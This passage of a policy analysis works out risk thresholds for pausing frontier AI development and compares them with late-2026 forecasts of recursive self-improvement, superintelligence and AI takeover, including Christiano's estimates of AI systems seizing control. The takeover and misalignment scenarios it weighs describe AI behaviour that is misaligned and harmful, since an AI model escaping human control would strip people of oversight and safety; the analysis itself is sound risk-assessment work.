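At a 5% credence, a pause is justified under the first and third methods but not the second. Averaging the thresholds is the hardest to defend, because it ignores how much each party has at stake. For the group as a whole, the cost–loss rule uses the total. Using the total also allows for compensation. At a 10% credence, a pause leaves the developer worse off by 1.5 and the citizens better off by a combined 13.5, so the citizens could cover the developer's loss and still gain.

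A majority vote would give nearly the same answer here, but it can go wrong when a few people have a great deal to lose. If one citizen is replaced by a seriously ill patient for whom a pause would cost 20, the total ratio rises to 14%, while the majority's threshold stays at 2.5%. At a 10% credence, the majority would vote for a pause whose total cost exceeds the expected loss. Nobody can compensate a patient who dies waiting, so it would be better to reduce that cost directly by exempting narrow medical AI from the pause.

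Developers are poorly placed to choose the threshold because their private cost–loss ratio leaves out most of the loss. Experts have a better claim to estimate the probability of that loss, but knowing how fast AI is improving doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much a patient's life or a year of growth is worth. That judgement belongs with an elected legislature. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that regulators could consult the public when deciding what level of risk is acceptable, which would help legislators learn about costs that polls miss.

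A legislature is still an imperfect judge, because it answers to voters in one country while people elsewhere share the danger and have no say. For example, if Americans bore half the cost of a pause but only a quarter of the loss from a catastrophe, Congress's threshold would be twice the world's. Many Americans don't trust their politicians with the decision either. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. The Fox News poll on careful development found voters split over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

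Whoever chooses the ratio should do so before the next major assessment. Afterwards, each side will know which threshold produces the decision it wants and can adjust its cost estimates to match. A law could direct an agency to order a pause when an independent panel's credence passes a fixed level, say 10%. That would shift the pressure to the panel, since an expert who wanted a pause could report 11% instead of 9%. Publishing each member's estimate and reasons separately would at least let outsiders see which members had changed their estimates and whether new evidence explained the change.

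## Calculated thresholds compared with published probabilities

A legislature writing a threshold into law would need a figure for every quantity in the rule, and the earlier estimates provide rough ones. A false alarm costs about 0.02 years of world output (range 0.002 to 0.14). In the same unit, the value V that human extinction would destroy is 116, and the loss L is 116q, where q is the chance that an unpaused takeoff ends in catastrophe. The least certain figure is e, the share of L that a pause prevents, because it depends on what rivals, inspectors and safety researchers do during the pause.

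### Four cases

The combinations below are illustrative, but every figure in them lies within the ranges found earlier.

| Case | C | C₁ | q | e | Loss prevented (eL) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10% | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.9% |
| Moderate danger | 0.03 | 0.03 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.58 | 5% |
| Low danger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.058 | 86% |
| Economic boom | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.23 | None |

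In the economic-boom case, a successful takeoff would raise output by 45%, the White House report's highest estimate, and a year's pause would delay that gain by a year. The pause would cost 0.45 and prevent a loss of only 0.23, so it would be a mistake even if takeoff were certain. A catastrophe would also destroy the boom, but counting this raises V by at most a sixth, which isn't enough to justify the pause. A higher q would be enough; if q were 5%, the same pause would have a threshold of 2.7%.

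In the other three cases, a pause costs the same whether or not takeoff has begun, and the threshold simplifies to

**p\* = C / (116 × eq)**

Here eq is how much a pause lowers the chance that a real takeoff ends in catastrophe. It is 2 percentage points in the high-danger case, 0.5 in the moderate-danger case and 0.05 in the low-danger case, a 40-fold difference, while C varies only 2.5-fold. The threshold runs from 0.9% to 86% mainly because people can disagree widely about how much safer a pause would make a takeoff.

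These cases leave out the much longer lives that a successful takeoff might bring. On Bostrom's life-years approach, with a q of 20% and the actual death rate, the cost–loss ratio was about 3%. If the pause prevents only a fifth of the loss, the threshold rises to about 15%. The cases also compare pausing now with never pausing. A chance to wait for better evidence would raise all the thresholds, as would the risk of losing credibility through a false alarm.

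### Which estimate matters most

The next table starts from the moderate-danger case, whose threshold is 5%, and changes one input at a time across its plausible range.

| Input | Range | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of everyone's life (V) | 670 to 116 | 0.9% | 5% |
| Cost of a pause (C and C₁ together) | 0.002 to 0.14 | 0.3% | 24% |
| Chance of catastrophe (q) | 75% to 1% | 0.3% | 26% |
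| Cost during takeoff (C₁ alone) | 0.03 to 0.95 | 5% | None |
| Protection fraction (e) | 0.80 to −0.01 | 0.6% | None |

Varying either the cost of a pause or the chance of catastrophe changes the threshold about 70-fold, but neither alone raises it above 26%. Someone who thinks takeoff has a 30% chance of happening could therefore accept the figure least favourable to a pause for either one and still favour pausing.

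The protection fraction, e, matters most. It ranges from 80%, if companies move their capability computing to safety research, to slightly below zero, if nobody learns anything. The threshold reaches 100% when the pause removes only about half a percent of the danger (e ≈ 0.005). Governments also have more influence over e than over any other input, since they choose what a pause covers and what companies must do during it.

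C₁ can also rule out a pause, but only if a successful takeoff would be extremely lucrative. In the moderate-danger case, delaying the takeoff by a year would have to cost at least 0.58 years of world output. A 45% boom is too small to rule out a pause, but it raises the threshold to 19%.

### Averaging over uncertain costs

A minister who can't tell which case is right can still get one threshold by dividing the cost of a pause by the average loss. For example, if a pause costs 5 and L is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 (illustrative figures), the average loss is 505. The expected cost of carrying on is then p multiplied by 505, so pausing has the lower expected cost once p exceeds 5/505, or about 1%. Averaging the thresholds for the two losses, 50% and 0.5%, gives about 25%, which is too high.

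A minister with a 10% credence who used the 25% threshold would not pause, and so would accept an expected loss of 50.5 to avoid a cost of 5. If L is 10, pausing costs 4 more than the expected loss it prevents, but if L is 1,000, it costs 95 less. Averaging the ratios treats wrongly pausing in the first case and wrongly continuing in the second as equally serious, whereas dividing average C by average L weights each mistake by its size.

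The same method works for the cases in the first table. A minister who thinks high, moderate and low danger equally likely should divide the average C, 0.033, by the average loss prevented, 0.99. This gives a threshold of 3.4%, while the average of the three thresholds is 31%. If the economic-boom case is equally likely too, the minister should put the averages into the general rule, which raises the threshold only to 4.3%. So a minister who gives a one-in-four chance to a case in which no pause is ever worthwhile still has good reason to pause at a credence of 5%.

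The threshold should be calculated from the average of eL, not from the average e multiplied by the average L. In these cases a pause works best where the danger is greatest, and multiplying separate averages would leave this out, raising the threshold from 3.4% to 4.6%.

The high-danger case strongly affects the result. Without it, the threshold for the moderate-danger and low-danger cases together would be 12.5%, but giving it a weight of only one in ten, and splitting the rest equally between the other two, lowers the threshold to 7.3%. A critic can fairly complain that whoever adds the most frightening case determines the result. But the method gives just as much weight to the possibility that a pause backfires. If a minister thinks a pause is as likely to add a tenth to the danger as to remove a tenth, the average value of e is zero, and the minister should not pause at any credence,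 however large L is.

### What the published probabilities describe

Many people published new forecasts in November 2026, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but they were forecasting different things. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, from the arrival of an AI system with particular abilities to the death of everyone on Earth. For the cost–loss rule, it is useful to separate claims that takeoff has begun, forecasts that some milestone will arrive by a date, and forecasts of catastrophe. Only a probability that takeoff has begun can be compared directly with p*.

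The probability that self-improvement has already started is the one people publish least often. Amodei thinks it has started but gives no percentage. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) states as fact that we are in the early-to-middle stages of recursive self-improvement, defined as runaway acceleration of AI research. Taken literally, this is a credence close to 100%, which would justify a pause in every case in the first table except the economic boom.

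Cotra's claim is easier to check but concerns a less demanding condition. Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. A single lasting doubling of the company's pace would cross the threshold, so this doesn't establish that the speed-up is causing further speed-up.

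*Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Cotra considers what would follow if about a year of progress took AI from a modest effect on the pace of research to doubling it. At the doubled pace, the same amount of progress would take six months and double the pace again. The next doubling would take three months, and the one after that six weeks. Together, these further doublings would never take more than a year, so capabilities would in theory become unlimited within that time, though Cotra expects progress to hit a ceiling on software efficiency eventually. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on smooth acceleration, so turning it into a credence requires an estimate of how likely smooth acceleration is.

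Even a direct question about takeoff might get inconsistent answers. Mowshowitz points out that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment. He suggests treating it as having clearly begun when people are increasingly out of the loop and progress should keep accelerating through what would once have been many years' worth of advances. That test is much stricter than asking whether AI's help with research has started to compound, so two people who agree about everything happening inside Anthropic could give very different answers depending on which test they use.

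### Forecasts of a milestone by a date

Lifland and colleagues give the most detailed forecasts. On 10 November they all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They want an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement.

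However, someone could accept a short timeline while thinking that the feedback loop behind a takeoff is weak. One of their simplest methods extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and still predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher by about the end of 2027.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has treated the two questions separately. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that software had been improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it had been growing. If so, the feedback loop would probably overcome diminishing returns once AI could do all the research, even with a fixed supply of computing power. This claim assumes full automation, so it is not an estimate of p. The probability of an explosion after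 full automation has to be multiplied by the probability of full automation. For illustration, if full automation had a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and an explosion then had a 60% chance of following, the chance of an explosion by this route would be 30%.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an explosion. Davidson divides the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour makes the whole research effort more productive, and that effort produces better AI. The evidence for the first link is much stronger than Davidson had expected, while the evidence for the second is only slightly stronger. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from helping at all, but the shortage could still limit its benefits later. The third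 link looks a little stronger, because some of the recent progress came from AI research becoming easier rather than from more effort. Davidson still considered an explosion "far from inevitable".

Several other forecasts are about superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave it "maybe a 1/3 chance" of arriving within a year if development does not slow (*Paul Christiano*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, 2026). Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, also gave about a one in three chance for the next year, in a statement that Häggström reproduces. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 without a slowdown, and infers that a pause or aggressive pacing may have to come within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher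 in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives Patel's own forecast without a percentage. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Early in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI already excels. AI can solve well-defined problems but rarely asks profound new questions. That weakness matters a great deal in mathematics, where the aim is understanding, but less in AI research, where a company that wants a better model needs only a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why.

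Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo discuss the chance that AI improves its own software on a roughly fixed amount of computing power, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks this is 10% to 20% likely over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Patel's introduction gives Erdil's figure as about 20% before 2029, which is the top of his range over a shorter period. The difference matters because, spread evenly, 10% over three years is about 3% a year, below the moderate-danger threshold of 5%, while 20% before 2029 is nearly 10% a year, well above it.

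To compare any of these forecasts with p*, we have to assume that a pause now would be as effective against a takeoff that begins next month as against one that began last month. For a one-year pause, the relevant figure is then the chance that takeoff has already begun or will begin within the year. The assumption gives generous weight to forecasts of distant events, because researchers may learn less before they have the dangerous system to study. But it could also be too strict, since safety knowledge gained during a pause would still help if takeoff began in 2029.

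The rule uses the probability of loss if AI development continues, so the forecasts that assume no slowdown are in the right form. A forecaster who expects governments to intervene will give a lower probability, and using that estimate as a reason not to intervene would be circular.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Christiano gave four probabilities within about a week. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said that an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as rapidly as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover, Christiano means that AI systems are in charge on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them would be about as helpless as an individual trying to stop the US military. Christiano also gave "maybe 20 percent" as the chance that, within a year, AI misalignment would prevent people from going about their normal lives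 (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). In the interview with Patel, Christiano described a takeover within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The fourth probability is the one-in-three chance of superintelligence.

The 20% and 10% figures are compatible because the 20% includes collateral damage that falls short of a takeover. The 50% figure applies to a three-year period and assumes maximum speed, and both qualifiers are easy to omit. Wilkins's article opens by applying the 50% to "the next year or so". *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) keeps the maximum-speed condition but gives no period.

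A probability of catastrophe corresponds to pq, so it should be compared with p* multiplied by q. This threshold is 0.09% in the high-danger case, 0.26% in the moderate-danger case and 0.86% in the low-danger case. If a takeover would be only half as bad as extinction, these figures double. Christiano's 10% probability of takeover is far above all of them, but it is inconsistent with the low-danger case, in which even a takeoff that had certainly begun would have only a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe.

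Christiano's figures imply a much higher q. Christiano puts the risk of takeover within a year at significantly more than 10% if developers move at full speed. If all of that risk comes from superintelligence, which has a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time, q is more than 30%. Shlegeris thinks superintelligent AI would probably take over, which puts q above 50%.

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety gave a median 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. People who think the danger is small rarely become leaders in AI safety, so the survey does not represent experts in general. Respondents also interpreted the question differently, and one would not count a loss of power if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The 25% covers every cause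 of disaster over 74 years, so to use it we would have to decide how much of that risk a pause this year could affect. Spreading the risk evenly gives 0.34% a year, just over the moderate-danger threshold of 0.26%. Most respondents would probably put much more of the risk in the next two decades, because their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers, which found a median estimate of 5% for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, is now mainly of historical interest because its 2,778 respondents answered before reasoning models existed. The middle half of their estimates for when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every job ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

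### The expert panel and its questions

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May to the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that AGI exists. The survey's definition of AGI requires an AI system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If most members do come to agree, the median expert expects this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

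The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the unconditional chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Spread evenly over the years to 2039, the 20% comes to about 1.5% a year. Using this rate for takeoff also assumes that takeoff and AGI would arrive at about the same time, though a takeoff could start years earlier or not happen at all.

The wording of an earlier question to the panel caused a dispute. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best description of events. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure. Someone who thought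 a runaway explosion was 51% likely, and that everyone would recognize it if it happened, might not know whether to answer 51% or 100%.

One of the report's authors defended the method, saying it lets the institute reward forecasters for predicting the panel's later judgement when no objective measure exists. The institute still changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario described very capable AI and that respondents could not reject all three scenarios. The author replied that choosing the best match allows for slower progress than any scenario describes, and that the question was not meant to capture extreme outcomes. The critics have the stronger argument about probability. The institute's newer AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half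 the panel will agree, though the answers are still forecasts of the panel's opinion.

The format of an answer can matter even more. In a 2023 study by the institute, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, people gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The panel's author regards this as a problem with measuring very small probabilities rather than with wording in general, but thresholds for catastrophe are small probabilities. The 5% median is above all three thresholds and the 1 in 15 million median is below them.

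The panel's forecasts may also be too low. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The panel made its AGI forecasts about six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which changed many other people's minds.

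The next table collects the main figures. The panel's 20% is the product of its 80% and 25%.

| Who and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff has begun** | | |
| Linch, 19 Nov 2026 | Recursive self-improvement is under way | Stated as fact |
| Cotra, 6 Nov 2026 | Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration | Looks true |
| **A milestone arrives by a date** | | |
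| Lifland and colleagues, 10 Nov 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028, without a slowdown | 35–65% |
| Christiano, 16 Nov 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | About 33% |
| Shlegeris, early Nov 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | About 33% |
| Patel, 13 Nov 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Expected |
| Kokotajlo, 27 Nov 2026 | Software-driven explosion within three years | Over 50% |
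| Erdil, 27 Nov 2026 | The same | 10–20% |
| Expert panel, Apr–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists by 2039 | 20% |
| **Catastrophe** | | |
| Christiano, 16 Nov 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, Nov 2026 lectures | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50% |
| AI safety leaders, Feb 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
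| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |

### Who should favour a pause

If we treat the dated forecasts as rough credences in a takeoff that a one-year pause would affect, the rule gives these answers.

| Credence | High danger (0.9%) | Moderate danger (5%) | Low danger (86%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 35–65% | Pause | Pause | Carry on |
| Christiano and Shlegeris, 33% | Pause | Pause | Carry on |
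| Erdil, 3–10% | Pause | Depends on the wording | Carry on |
| Expert panel, 1.5% | Pause | Carry on | Carry on |

In the economic-boom case, everyone should continue development. The highest credence is more than 40 times the lowest, but these differences affect the decision only in the moderate-danger case. Moving from high danger to low danger changes the decision for everyone. For most of these people, then, arguments about how much a pause would achieve matter more than further arguments about the date of superintelligence.

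The expert panel is the main exception. In the moderate-danger case, it disagrees with Lifland and colleagues about the probability, and a new survey might narrow the gap because the panel has not yet had a chance to respond to METR's findings. Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, also disagrees with Lifland and colleagues mainly about the probability.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, but they disagree about pausing, which Erdil considers premature. One reason is probably that they would assign different values to q, since they also dispute how well powerful AI would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. Another is the value of waiting, since one argument in their discussion is that people still wouldn't understand the stakes if a pause came now. If waiting put only a tenth of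 the preventable loss at risk and then revealed whether takeoff had begun, the moderate-danger threshold for pausing now would rise from 5% to 34%. At that threshold, Erdil should wait but Kokotajlo should not if the 50% applies to the coming year, so the gap between their probabilities would affect the decision.

Christiano argues that developers should stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is better, because an adversary could otherwise steal the models or methods and race ahead when the developers later slowed down for safety. The four cases leave out this reason for pausing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, expects the security work to take at least months and possibly six to 12. In the model, this work would raise the protection fraction, e, of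 a later pause. Doubling e from 0.1 to 0.2 in the moderate-danger case would halve the threshold for that pause to 2.6%.

Christiano admits that few people share this view. Someone who accepted Christiano's probabilities and still opposed a one-year pause would have to think it could achieve very little. With a one-in-three chance of takeoff and a q of 30%, a pause with a cost of 0.02 is justified if it removes about 0.2% of the danger. If it also delayed a 45% economic boom, it would have to remove about 1%.
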